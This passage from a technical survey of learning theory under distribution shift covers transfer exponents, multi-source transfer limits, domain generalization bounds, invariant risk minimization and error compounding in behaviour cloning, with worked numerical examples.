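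*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which exact matching must fail. The source is uniform on [−1, 1], the target is uniform on [0, 1], and h outputs 1 for inputs above 0 and 0 otherwise. The average output of h is 1/2 on the source and 1 on the target. Removing target inputs cannot fix this mismatch unless the learner also rejects much of the source. Yet the target is the upper half of the source, so the density ratio never exceeds 2. Their method therefore only limits how many times larger certain averages may be on the target than on the source.

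If the learner may reject a share η of source inputs, they bound the error on accepted target inputs by

ε_T(h*) + (ε_S(h*) + the best source error in H)/η + ε.

If all three errors are 1% and η is 10%, this comes to 21% plus ε. Raising η to 50% lowers it to 5% plus ε, but the learner may then refuse half of the inputs that resemble its training data.

A learner may also refuse more often for some groups of people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against their method for tasks such as classifying gender from photographs when most of the training images show light-skinned faces. They recommend collecting more varied data, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

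## How much source data is worth when some target labels are available

In the bounds so far, more source data cannot reduce the divergence or λ, so the guarantee may never approach 0. In their work on the value of target data, Hanneke and Kpotufe instead asked how low a target error any learner can guarantee, given n_S labelled source examples and n_T labelled target examples.

They measure a predictor against the best one in H. Its excess source error is

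ex_S(h) = ε_S(h) − (lowest source error in H),

and its excess target error ex_T(h) is the same expression for T. Their main results assume that a single predictor h* is the best in H for both domains. This allows the label probabilities to differ between S and T, so covariate shift need not hold. But covariate shift does not guarantee a shared best predictor either, as the earlier example of fitting a line to y = x² showed.

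### The transfer exponent

A number ρ > 0 is a transfer exponent from S to T if, for some constant C, every h in H satisfies

ex_T(h)^ρ ≤ C · ex_S(h).

The smallest such ρ is the most informative. Halving the bound on the excess target error requires halving the excess source error if ρ = 1, but cutting it to a quarter if ρ = 2.

For example, let H be the class of thresholds, with source inputs uniform on [0, 2], target inputs uniform on [0, 1] and a true threshold of 1/2 in both domains. As a predictor's threshold moves away from 1/2 within [0, 1], target error grows twice as fast as source error, because target inputs are twice as dense there. Beyond 1, target error stays at 1/2 and source error is at least 1/4. Target error is therefore never more than twice source error, so ρ = 1 with C = 2. A learner with 0.01% source error has at most 0.02% target error, and its target error falls at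 the same rate as if it had target data.

A bound based on a divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. The thresholds 0 and 1 each have an error of 1/4 on the source and 1/2 on the target, so the Y-discrepancy is 1/4. A bound that adds this to the source error never falls below 25%, however much data the learner has. Half the HΔH-divergence, which covers all pairs of thresholds, is 1/2. As before, the divergence is large because of predictors that the learner would not choose.

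Transfer can also be easier in one direction than in the other. Suppose the true threshold is 0 and the target inputs are uniform on [−1, 1]. The source has the same density as the target to the left of 0, but to the right its density at x is x, so it produces few inputs just above 0. A predictor with a threshold at t > 0 has a source error of t²/2 and a target error of t/2 (0.5% and 5% at t = 0.1), so ρ = 2. In the opposite direction, from T to S, the exponent is 1. Total variation, Wasserstein distance and the HΔH-divergence are the same in both directions, so they cannot reflect this difference.

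The exponent does not require the supports to overlap. For the two concentric spheres, ρ = 1 and C = 1. The exponent can also be below 1, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. If the source density near the true threshold is proportional to 1/√|x|, most source inputs lie close to the boundary, and ρ = 1/2. Then 1,000 source examples locate the threshold about as precisely as a million target examples. Even the localized Y-discrepancy does not capture this, because it treats errors under S and T symmetrically.

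### The best rate from two samples

How fast a learner improves also depends on label noise. The noise condition for the source is that, for some constant c and some β_S between 0 and 1, every h in H satisfies

P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ c · ex_S(h)^β_S,

and β_T plays the same role for the target. With β = 1, a predictor that often disagrees with h* must also make many more mistakes, as when labels have no noise. With β = 0, the condition always holds. A learner with n examples from a single distribution and a class of VC dimension d can reach an excess error of order (d/n)^(1/(2−β)), apart from logarithms. This ranges from d/n for β = 1 to √(d/n) for β = 0.

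For two samples, Hanneke and Kpotufe's lower bound on the excess target error, mentioned earlier, is a constant times

min{ (d/n_S)^(1/((2−β_S)ρ)), (d/n_T)^(1/(2−β_T)) }.

The lower bound holds for d of at least 9, ρ of at least 1 and noise parameters below 1, if at least one sample is large enough. The proof constructs many pairs of domains on d points. These pairs have different best predictors, but their labels are so similar that the two samples cannot reliably distinguish the pairs. Hanneke and Kpotufe also gave a learner that reaches this rate up to logarithmic factors.

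The first term in the minimum is what a learner can achieve with source data alone, and the second is what it can achieve with target data alone. So a learner that knew which sample was more informative could throw the other away and lose only a constant factor. To see why, convert the source sample into an equivalent number of target labels. Ignoring constants and d, that number is

n_S^((2−β_T)/((2−β_S)ρ)),

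or n_S^(1/ρ) if both domains are equally noisy. With ρ = 2, a million source labels count as about 1,000 target labels, and with ρ = 3, as about 100. Adding the two effective sample sizes gives at most twice the larger one.

The example with ρ = 2 confirms the conversion. The closest input to the right of the true threshold is typically about 0.0014 away among a million source inputs and about 0.002 away among 1,000 target inputs.

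Noise can change these values greatly. With ρ = 2, β_S = 1 and β_T = 0, a million clean source labels are worth about a million noisy target labels. If the source is noisy and the target is clean, a million source labels are worth only about 32 target labels.

### Reaching the rate without knowing ρ

A learner usually does not know ρ or the noise parameters, so it cannot calculate which sample is better. It can train one predictor on each sample and compare them on held-out target labels, but this can waste good source data. Suppose the target label is 1 with probability 52% for every input, H contains only the two constant predictors, and the learner has already identified "always 1" as the better one from a huge source sample. In a sample of 100 target labels, 0 is the majority about 31% of the time. If the learner uses 100 target labels for training and another 100 for validation, 0 is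 the majority in both sets about 10% of the time, and the learner then discards the correct source predictor.

Hanneke and Kpotufe's learner uses both samples:

1. Find the predictor ĥ_S with the lowest training error on the source.
2. Keep every h in H whose source training error exceeds that of ĥ_S by at most c√(D·A) + c·A. Here D is the share of source examples on which h and ĥ_S disagree, A = (d/n_S) ln(n_S/d) + ln(1/δ)/n_S, and c is a constant.
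3. Among the predictors kept, choose the one with the lowest training error on the target.

The margin in step 2 allows for sampling error, which is smaller for predictors that rarely disagree. With high probability, h* therefore stays in the set. Every predictor in the set has low excess source error, so by the definition of ρ its excess target error is also limited. Because h* is still available in step 3, the learner also does about as well as it would with the target sample alone. The learner gets both guarantees at once without using ρ.

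This learner relies on the source and target sharing a best predictor. If the best source predictor h_S* is not the best for the target, step 2 may remove the one that is. A safer rule is to use ĥ_S unless its target training error exceeds that of the best target-trained predictor by more than sampling error could explain. The excess target error of this rule is at most of the order of the target-only rate, or of ex_T(h_S*) plus a source term that shrinks as n_S grows, whichever is smaller. Suppose ex_T(h_S*) is 2 percentage points, labels have no noise and d = 10. Unlimited source data then leaves an excess error of 2 percentage points, and the target sample becomes more useful at around 500 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

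### Deciding which labels to buy

Unlabelled target inputs can help a learner decide whether to pay for source or target labels. For this purpose, Hanneke and Kpotufe define a marginal transfer exponent γ, which compares disagreements instead of errors:

P_T(h ≠ h_S*)^γ ≤ C · P_S(h ≠ h_S*) for every h in H.

If the source and target share a best predictor, γ/β_S is also a valid transfer exponent. Without noise, γ and ρ are equal, and reaching an excess target error of ε takes about d/ε target labels or d/ε^γ source labels. For d = 10, γ = 2 and ε = 1%, that means 1,000 target labels or 100,000 source labels, so source labels are the better buy only if they are more than 100 times cheaper. For ε = 0.1%, they have to be more than 1,000 times cheaper.

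The learner can make nearly the best choice without estimating γ. It buys source and target labels in batches, roughly doubling its spending each round. It stops when the target labels alone guarantee the desired accuracy, or when all predictors still plausible on the source data agree closely on the unlabelled target inputs. Its total cost is within logarithmic factors of the cheaper plan's cost.

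### When both samples together beat either one

The result that one sample is enough concerns the worst case over all pairs of domains with a given ρ. For particular pairs, the two samples can complement each other. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2026) gives an example with a spurious feature. Each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the label is x₁ plus noise. The features are always equal in the source but independent in the target. Each predictor in H multiplies one feature by a constant, and the loss is squared error.

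A learner cannot tell from source data alone which feature to use, and if it picks x₂, its excess target error can be 2. With only 100 target labels, the learner can usually identify x₁ but estimates its coefficient imprecisely, so its excess error is about 0.01. With both samples, the learner uses the target labels to select the feature and a million source labels to estimate the coefficient, which reduces the excess error to about 0.000001.

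The general theory compares the weak modulus, which is the largest excess target error among predictors with low excess source error, with the strong modulus. In simplified form, the strong modulus considers only those predictors that also have low excess target error, because the target sample would rule out the rest. A guarantee based on the weak modulus can only match what the better of the two samples gives alone, and the same is true of guarantees based on the transfer exponent, the discrepancies or Wasserstein distance. The strong modulus can give a better guarantee, but Hanneke and Kpotufe show that it gives no improvement when the loss is convex and H contains every weighted average of its members. If H in the example contained all such averages, every predictor αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂ would be equally good on the source. Only target labels could determine α, so the error would again shrink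 like 1/n_T.

Their learner finds the predictors that are plausible on each sample and returns one that is plausible on both. If no predictor is, it returns the one with the lowest source error among those plausible on the target. The table compares the learner with common methods, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Always matches the better sample? | Always captures gains from combining samples? |
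|---|---|---|
| Choose between two predictors by target validation | No | No |
| Pool the samples and train once | No | No |
| Restrict H using the source, then train on the target | Only guaranteed with a shared best predictor | No |
| Keep the source predictor unless target data clearly reject it | Yes | No |
| Intersect the two sets of plausible predictors | Yes | Yes |

If all source labels are 0, all target labels are 1 and the source sample is larger, the pooled predictor is wrong on every target example. The third method is an idealised form of fine-tuning, in which source data determine the lower layers of a neural network and target data train the upper ones.

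Samples can also complement each other by covering different inputs. Zhou and Yang (2025), in *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, study regression under covariate shift, with target inputs uniform on [0, 1] and a source density of a·x^(a−1), which is close to 0 near x = 0. If the unknown function has smoothness s, using both samples improves the rate only when a > 2 + 1/(2s) and n_T lies between about n_S^((2s+1)/(2s+a)) and n_S. The best squared error is then of order

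(n_T/n_S)^(1/(a−1)) · n_T^(−2s/(2s+1)).

For s = 1, a = 4 and a million source examples, the useful range is from about 1,000 to a million target examples. At n_T = 31,600, each sample alone gives an error of about 0.001, ignoring constants, and together they give about 0.0003. Only about 100 of the million source inputs lie below 0.1, compared with about 3,160 of the target inputs. The combined estimate therefore relies mostly on the target sample near 0 and mostly on the source sample elsewhere.

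This gain occurs even though both the loss and the class of smooth functions are convex. It shows a limit of the moduli, which measure a predictor's total error but not where in the input space the errors occur. Hanneke and Kpotufe leave open whether their moduli give the right rates for such nonparametric classes.

Xiang, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Synergistic Learning in Domain Adaptation with a Known Link*, find that combining source and target data can reduce error even when the inputs have the same distribution in both domains. In their setting, the target function g is the integral of the source function f. If f has smoothness s, the squared error in estimating g is of order 1/n_S with n_S source samples alone and n_T^(−(2s+2)/(2s+3)) with n_T target samples alone. With both, it is of order 1/√(n_S·n_T) when n_T is between n_S and n_S^((2s+3)/(2s+1)).

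A rough calculation explains this rate. The function g can be written as a sum of waves of increasing frequency. Estimating the k slowest waves from the target sample gives an error of about 1/n_T for each. Integrating the source estimate divides the squared error in wave j by j², so using it for the faster waves adds about 1/(k·n_S). The total, k/n_T + 1/(k·n_S), is smallest when k = √(n_T/n_S). For s = 1, 10,000 source examples and 100,000 target examples, either sample alone gives an error of about 0.0001, and both together give about 0.00003. The preprint omits the proofs, but its simulations agree with the predicted rates. If g is the derivative of f instead, combining samples with similar input distributions does not improve the rate.

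### Many sources and the cost of not knowing which to trust

With one source, a learner can match the better sample without knowing how the domains are related. With many sources, this can be impossible. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, consider N sources that all share their best predictor with the target. Suppose that the learner knows how the sources rank by transfer exponent, and that every domain has the same noise parameter β. It can then reach the best possible rate, up to logarithms, by considering only pools of the t highest-ranked samples, including the target sample. With 20 sources, this means 21 candidate pools instead of about 2 million. The rate is

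min over t of (n_(1) + … + n_(t))^(−1/((2−β)ρ̄_t)),

where n_(i) is the size of the sample ranked i and ρ̄_t is the average exponent of the first t samples, weighted by their sizes. If β = 1, the learner does not even need the ranking, because pooling everything is nearly optimal.

The no-free-lunch theorem applies when β is below 1 and each source has fewer than 2/β − 1 labels, which means at most two labels per source for β = 0.5 and at most 18 for β = 0.1. With enough such sources, a learner that has the ranking can reach any desired accuracy, but a learner without it cannot guarantee a better rate than the target sample alone would give.

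The proof relies on a few good sources being hidden among many poor ones. Suppose the learner only has to find the correct label of one input. Each of 100 good sources supplies two correct labels for it. Poor sources rarely produce this input, and when they do, their labels are almost coin flips. With enough poor sources, about a million will supply two correct labels by chance, and about a million will supply two wrong ones. Each of these counts varies by about 1,000, so the 100 extra correct pairs from the good sources are undetectable.

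Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, prove that more labels per source do not solve this problem if the number of sources grows fast enough, even though they give a learner more evidence about each source. For any number n of labels per source and any β between 0 and 1, their construction needs at least n^(nβ/(1−β)) sources. With β = 0.5 and n = 10, that is ten billion sources, of which about 4.6 million follow the target distribution. A learner that knows which these are has about 46 million labels from the target distribution. Without that knowledge, no learner can beat the rate that about a million such labels would give, ignoring constants. Pooling all the sources nearly achieves this rate. Whether a similar result holds with far fewer sources is an open question.

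Two sources are enough to cause trouble in another setting. Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, study the estimation of d parameters when each source's parameters may differ from the target's by an unknown amount. They define the cost of adaptation as the worst-case ratio between the squared error of a learner that does not know these differences and that of one that does. With one source, the cost is at most logarithmic. With a fixed number of sources, two or more, each with n examples, it is of order

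max{ n/(d·n_T), 1 }.

For example, suppose the target's parameters equal those of one of two sources, but the target sample is too small to show which. The squared gap between the sources can then be of order 1/n_T, so a learner that doesn't know the right source can have an error of that order. A learner that knew it would have an error of order d/n. For d = 10, 100 target examples and 100,000 examples per source, the ratio of the two errors is of order 100. Larger source samples increase this ratio, because they reduce the error only for the learner that knows which source to use.

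Chakraborty and Maity propose methods that reduce this penalty when the learner knows how the sources rank, when the sources form clusters with similar parameters, or when the unhelpful sources differ enough from the target for a test to exclude them.

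## Guarantees for domains never seen in training

With a few target labels, a learner can check how well its source data apply to the target. In domain generalization, no target data exist until the model is in use, so the learner instead needs an assumption about how domains arise. Researchers often assume that domains are random draws from a fixed distribution over domains, or that the target is a mixture of the training domains. Without an assumed connection between the training domains and the target, a learner can still have a guarantee, but only relative to other predictors that fit the training domains.

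### Domains as random draws

Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott posed the problem in 2011 for flow cytometry, which measures properties of individual blood cells. Before diagnosing leukaemia, a specialist has to pick out the cells of one type, such as lymphocytes. The measurements vary between patients for biological and technical reasons, so each patient is a separate domain. Laboratories keep records of many past patients whose cells specialists have sorted, and the task is to use these records to sort a new patient's cells automatically.

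*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of this work, assumes that each patient's distribution is drawn independently from a meta-distribution. The predictor takes as input a cell and the distribution of all the patient's cells. The learner never trains on the new patient, but the predictor needs that patient's unlabelled cells.

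The two hospitals show why the second input can help. Suppose hospitals differ only in how common the infection is, as A and B do under label shift. The share of patients with a fever then determines the prevalence. The best rule predicts infection for patients with a fever at hospitals where more than about 18% of patients have one, and no infection for everyone else. Its error is 5% at A and 12% at B, an average of 8.5%. Without the fever rate, no predictor can have an average error below 11.25%. More generally, Blanchard and colleagues prove that their ideal predictor matches the best predictor for each domain if the input distribution determines the labelling rule. That condition fails if some hospitals differ by covariate shift instead, because the same fever rate can then occur with different chances of infection.

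With N training domains and n examples from each, Blanchard and colleagues bound the gap between the average training loss and the expected loss on a new domain. For kernel methods with a Gaussian-type kernel, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

√((ln N + ln(1/δ))/n) + 1/√N + √(ln(1/δ)/N).

The first term comes from estimating each domain's input distribution, and it shrinks as n grows. The other two depend only on the number of domains, so 20 patients count as 20 draws even with a million cells from each.

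The bound is also on the average error across domains, which can hide failures in some of them. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that an average error of 25% could mean 100% error in a quarter of the domains and none in the rest.

### Counting domains instead of examples

Suppose a developer sets an error limit of 10% and tests one fixed predictor at 20 randomly chosen hospitals, with enough patients at each to measure the error precisely. The predictor passes at all 20. If it failed at a share p of all hospitals, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^20, which is below 5% once p exceeds 13.9%. So we can say with 95% confidence that it fails at no more than about 14% of hospitals. A common shortcut, 3 divided by the number of hospitals tested, gives 15%. Testing more patients at the same hospitals can't lower this bound. Lowering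 it to 1% would require the predictor to pass at all of about 300 hospitals.

This calculation applies only to a predictor chosen before the test. If a learner searches 1,000 candidates for one that passes at all 20 hospitals, adding up the failure probabilities raises the limit from 14% to 39%.

For an infinite class H, Dwork and colleagues adapt the VC dimension, using domains in place of examples. Given an error limit τ and a margin α, H shatters a set of domains if, for every way of sorting them into passes and failures, some predictor in H has an error below τ − α on every pass and above τ on every failure. The domain shattering dimension, G, is the size of the largest set that H shatters.

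Their learner chooses the predictor whose highest training error on any one domain is lowest. They assume that some predictor in H has an error below τ − α on every domain, by enough to allow for sampling error within each domain. With n training domains, the share of new domains on which the chosen predictor exceeds τ is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

(G ln² n + ln(1/δ)) / n.

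Minimising the average error over the pooled data can fail here. Suppose one predictor has an error of 30% on every domain, while another has an error of 0% on half of them and 50% on the other half. Pooled training selects the second because its average error is 25%. If the highest acceptable error on a domain is 30%, that predictor fails on half of all domains.

Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (G + ln(1/δ))/n, though it requires a few extra domains in the family and a slightly stricter error limit. The squared logarithm in the upper bound makes a large difference. For G = 10, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 domains, the upper bound is about 48% and the lower bound about 1.3%, ignoring constants.

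### How the domain shattering dimension relates to the VC dimension

Either dimension can be larger than the other. If all the domains are alike, G is at most 1, however rich H is. More generally, if every domain has a Y-discrepancy of at most α/2 from one of a few representative domains, G is at most the number of representatives.

G can also exceed the VC dimension. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, but a domain's labels can alternate along the line, so that a threshold's error repeatedly crosses 30% as the threshold moves. Domains that alternate in different places can produce every pattern of passes and failures. Shattering k domains this way takes 2^k thresholds, and fitting more rises and falls into one domain makes each of them smaller, so k grows only like log(1/α). Dwork and colleagues' construction shatters four domains with a margin of 1% and seven with a margin of 0.1%.

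For any class of VC dimension d, G is at most of order d·log(1/α), and some classes reach that order. The proof of the upper bound replaces each of k shattered domains with a sample of about k/α² points, for a total of about k²/α². The 2^k predictors that shatter the domains must all label these points differently, but a class of VC dimension d can produce only about (k²/α²)^d labellings, so k is limited.

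This argument fails without a margin. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) study predictors that may output several labels at once. They count a domain as a failure if the output misses any one label too often, with a sharp cut-off between success and failure. With two or more input features, linear predictors of this kind can shatter any number of domains. Tsibulsky and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming that the inputs of each class are Gaussian, with a covariance whose shape is the same in every domain. For two labels, ten features and a failure rate of at most 10%, their formula gives about 5,500 training domains, ignoring constants.

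### Targets that mix the training domains

A different assumption needs no random sampling of domains. Suppose the target is a mixture of the k training domains with unknown weights π₁, …, π_k. Error is an average, so

ε_T(h) = π₁ε₁(h) + … + π_kε_k(h) ≤ max over i of ε_i(h).

The right-hand side is the exact error on the worst mixture, which puts all its weight on one domain. A learner therefore gets the best guarantee over all mixtures by minimising its largest error on any training domain. Mehryar Mohri, Gary Sivek and Ananda Theertha Suresh used this min-max objective in 2019, with limits on how far the weights could vary.

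At the two hospitals under label shift, "always healthy" has an error of 5% at A and 20% at B, while "infected if fever" has errors of 10.5% and 12%. The min-max choice is "infected if fever", which guarantees an error of at most 12%. If A supplied 90% of the training data, pooled training would choose "always healthy", because its pooled error is 6.5% compared with about 10.7%, and would misdiagnose 20% of patients at B.

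Here the mixtures of A and B are exactly the hospitals with a prevalence between 5% and 20% and the same relation between infection and fever. At a hospital with a prevalence of 50%, the rule "infected if fever" has an error of 15%, which is above the guarantee. A bound for such targets needs another term. It is enough to add the total variation distance between the target and the nearest mixture, measured on inputs and labels together. That distance is 0.3 here, so the bound is 42%.

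*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that uses the Wasserstein distance to any chosen mixture, for losses that change gradually. The learner has no target data, so it cannot calculate the extra term in either version.

### Domains with no assumed connection

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, dropped all assumptions about how the target relates to the sources. They had in mind rural clinics with little data that use diagnostic tools developed by data-rich hospitals. An absolute guarantee is impossible without such assumptions, because if all the source populations are identical and the target is very different, even complete knowledge of the sources may reveal nothing about the target.

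They therefore define a guarantee relative to a benchmark set of all predictors in H with an error of at most b on each source. On any target, the learner's error must be at most that of the worst predictor in this set, plus a small ε. Source data alone give no reason to prefer one member of the set to another.

Suppose everyone over 60 is infected and nobody else is, and H contains every age cut-off. If the only source has ages spread evenly from 0 to 100 and b is 5%, the benchmark set contains the cut-offs from 55 to 65. On a target with the same ages, the worst of these has an error of 5%, so the guarantee is useful. On a target where everyone is between 60 and 65, the cut-off of 65 is always wrong, so the guarantee is vacuous. The guarantee is also nearly vacuous if the target reverses the labels, because every cut-off in the set then has a high error.

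The number of labelled examples this takes depends on how strictly the benchmark treats failures. Suppose some predictor in H has an error of at most a on every source, with a < b. For k sources and a class of VC dimension d, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that the worst-case requirement is, up to logarithms,

b/(b − a)² · k · (d + ln(1/δ)).

If the benchmark set may also include predictors that exceed b on up to a share γ of the sources, 1/γ replaces k, so the requirement falls from order dk to order d for constant a, b, γ and δ. The table uses d = 100, a = 5%, b = 10% and δ = 0.05, and ignores constants and logarithms.

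| Number of sources | No failures allowed | Failures allowed on 10% of sources |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 412,000 examples | 41,200 examples |
| 10,000 | 41.2 million examples | 41,200 examples |

The saving arises because a predictor that fails on many sources is easier to detect than one that fails on a single source. In the construction behind the lower bound, every predictor but one has error above b on exactly one source. Only examples from that source can reveal the failure, so the learner must draw many examples from every source. But sampling sources at random soon reveals a predictor that fails on more than 10% of them. The learner draws a small batch from each sampled source, records which predictors have error above (a + b)/2 on that batch, and returns one with the fewest such failures.

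The learner that needs fewer resources has a larger benchmark set, whose worst member may do worse on the target. It is therefore a good choice only if a predictor that does well on 90% of the sources is about as trustworthy as one that does well on all of them.

The relaxed benchmark also helps when domains do come from a meta-distribution. The number of domains the learner needs still depends on the domain shattering dimension, but the total number of labelled examples no longer has to grow with the number of domains if we accept failure on an additional share γ of new domains.

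A small labelled target sample does not reduce the amount of source data needed in the worst case. The lower bound remains until the number of target labels reaches the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², which is enough to learn from the target alone.

### Searching for an invariant rule

Another approach looks for a rule that holds in every domain. Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues proposed a way to find one with neural networks in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). A feature extractor φ and a label head h minimise the average error over E training domains,

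(1/E) · Σ ε_e(h∘φ),

under the constraint that h is the best possible head for φ in every one of those domains. In practice, the method adds a penalty, the squared gradient of each domain's loss with respect to h, because this gradient is 0 when h is optimal.

Domain-adversarial training tries to give the features the same distribution in every domain. Invariant risk minimization instead requires the relation between features and labels to be the same in every domain, but lets the distribution of the features change. This suits covariate shift but not every kind of shift. In the example with label shift, a patient with a fever has a 30% chance of infection at A and a 67% chance at B, so fever violates the constraint. With a loss that scores predicted probabilities, even a constant feature violates it, because the best constant prediction is 5% at A and 20% at B.

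Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how many training domains, E, the method needs. In their model, some features have a fixed Gaussian distribution given the label, while d_e other features have means that vary by domain. If the inputs are a linear function of these features and the representation φ is also linear, the method finds the best invariant predictor when E > d_e, apart from degenerate cases. If E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses the varying features satisfies the invariance constraint with lower training error, so the method selects it instead.

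A small example shows how this happens. Labels are 1 or −1 with equal probability. The mean of an invariant feature, z₀, equals the label, and the means of two other features, z₁ and z₂, depend on the domain. All the standard deviations are 1. The table gives the means of z₁ and z₂ for label 1, and label −1 reverses their signs.

| Domain | Means of z₁ and z₂ | Error using z₀ alone | Error using 2z₀ + z₁ + z₂ |
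|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 1 and 0 | 15.9% | 11.0% |
| Training domain 2 | 0 and 1 | 15.9% | 11.0% |
| New domain | −1 and −1 | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| More extreme new domain | −2 and −2 | 15.9% | 79.3% |

Neither z₁ nor z₂ is reliable on its own, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both training domains. The constraint therefore allows the sum, which lowers the training error. Adding the third domain to the training set would rule the sum out, but adding a domain with means of 0.5 and 0.5 would not, because the sum behaves there as it does in the original two.

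An image may have hundreds of features that vary between domains, so the condition E > d_e is hard to meet. The original paper's theorem required a number of domains proportional to the number of parameters in the representation, though two domains were often enough in its experiments. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple problem in which a practical version of the method fails even though two domains are enough to identify the invariant predictors. This version defines invariance too loosely, so extra domains from the same family would not help.

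For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training domains and all features everywhere else. With 1,000 varying features, it can match the invariant predictor on all but about 3 in 100 trillion training inputs, so the penalty is almost 0. In a domain far enough from all the training domains, it behaves like a predictor trained on pooled data for nearly every input. If the varying features there are strong enough and have the opposite relation to the label from the one in training, its error is above about 97%. The theorem shows that such a predictor nearly satisfies the training objective, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the method needs training domains that roughly cover the possible targets, and that pooled training should then work about as well.

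### Comparisons with pooled training

Researchers usually test these methods by training on all domains but one and measuring accuracy on the one left out. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had helped invent invariant risk minimization, used a set of tests called DomainBed to compare many methods under the same conditions. Carefully tuned pooled training matched or beat the prominent specialised methods, according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026).

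Later comparisons have mostly produced similar results. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the success of pooled training a "persistent puzzle" and cites similar findings on other benchmarks. It also quotes a 2025 comparison in which ERM++, an improved version of pooled training, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. *Rural Readiness* describes well-tuned pooled training as highly competitive.

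Blanchard and colleagues found that their method beat pooling on synthetic data and three real applications. Yeom and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on tests where class frequencies vary between domains, but the bound that motivates their training loss cannot explain these gains. It replaces a Wasserstein distance between features with a sum that includes the diameter of the whole feature space. The distance can never exceed that diameter, so the bound is never tighter than one that uses the diameter alone.

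Pooling may succeed partly because benchmark labels rarely conflict. A drawing and a photograph of a horse have the same label, so a flexible network can fit both domains without favouring either. When the labelling rule changes between domains, no single predictor can be best in all of them, and *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* argues for giving the predictor information about the domain, much as the fever rate helped at the two hospitals.

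These benchmarks are also too small to test claims about a meta-distribution. PACS, a common one, has four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), so holding one out leaves three for training. By the earlier calculation, even a fixed predictor that passes on three randomly drawn domains could fail on up to 63% of domains in the meta-distribution, at 95% confidence.

### Whether deployment belongs to the assumed family

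None of these bounds can establish that the place where a model will be used belongs to the assumed family of domains. The 14% limit requires the 20 test hospitals to be a random sample of the hospitals that will use the model. If the test hospitals volunteered because they keep good records, the limit applies only to hospitals that would have volunteered. The 12% guarantee for mixtures of A and B does not cover a hospital in an epidemic. More data from A and B would not show whether an epidemic is coming.

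Suppose one deployment in ten falls outside the family, and the model may fail in every such case. The limit on failures then rises from about 14% to 22.5%. The one-in-ten figure would have to come from knowledge of the hospitals, because the training domains contain no examples from outside the family.

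## Policies that create their own distribution shift

The target distributions considered so far do not depend on the learner's actions. For example, a hospital's diagnosis of one patient does not affect who the next patient is. But when a program drives a car, each turn of the wheel affects what the camera records next. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the program receives images that a good driver would rarely produce.

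A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. The simplest way to train one is behaviour cloning, which applies ordinary supervised learning to a record of an expert's states and actions. The source is the distribution of states the expert visits, and the target is the distribution of states the policy visits once it acts. Nobody can sample the target before the policy exists, and retraining the policy changes the target.

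### How an error rate of 1% can cost 37 steps in 100

In this setting T denotes the number of steps in a task, not the target distribution. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π. Let ε be the probability that π chooses a different action from the expert π* in the expert's states, averaged over the T steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of T:

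J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The proof is short if the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Start π and π* in the same state, and let chance events turn out the same way for both. They follow the same path, at the same cost, until they first choose different actions. If ε_t is the probability that π differs from the expert in the expert's state at step t, the probability that they have separated by step t is at most ε_1 + … + ε_t. After that, π costs at most 1 more per step than the expert. Adding up over all steps,

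J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σ_t (ε_1 + … + ε_t) ≤ T(ε_1 + … + ε_T) = T²ε.

Now suppose a mistake can never be undone, as when a car ends up in a ditch. The expert's cost is 0. The policy errs with probability ε at each step until its first mistake, and every step from then on costs 1. Its expected cost is

Σ_t (1 − (1 − ε)^t) = T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε.

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this is about 37. If each mistake affected only one step and the policy then returned to the expert's path, the expected cost would be Tε = 1.

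A reversible mistake can have nearly the same effect. Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, works through an example by Kääriäinen in which a classifier labels each item in a sequence using the previous label as an input. The labels in any true sequence are all the same, and the classifier repeats the previous label with probability 1 − ε. In training, the previous label is always correct, so the error rate is ε. In use, the classifier receives its own previous prediction, so it repeats a mistake until another error happens to correct it.

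The table gives expected costs for T = 100.

| ε | Each mistake costs one step | Mistakes passed along a sequence | One mistake never undone | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 28.7 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

For small ε, the last two kinds of mistake lead to an expected loss of about half the bound. A policy can reach the bound exactly if all its mistakes on the expert's path come at the first step and are permanent. With ε = 0.001, it could err at the first step 10% of the time and never again on the expert's path. Each mistake would lose all 100 steps, so the expected loss is 10.

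### Recovering from mistakes

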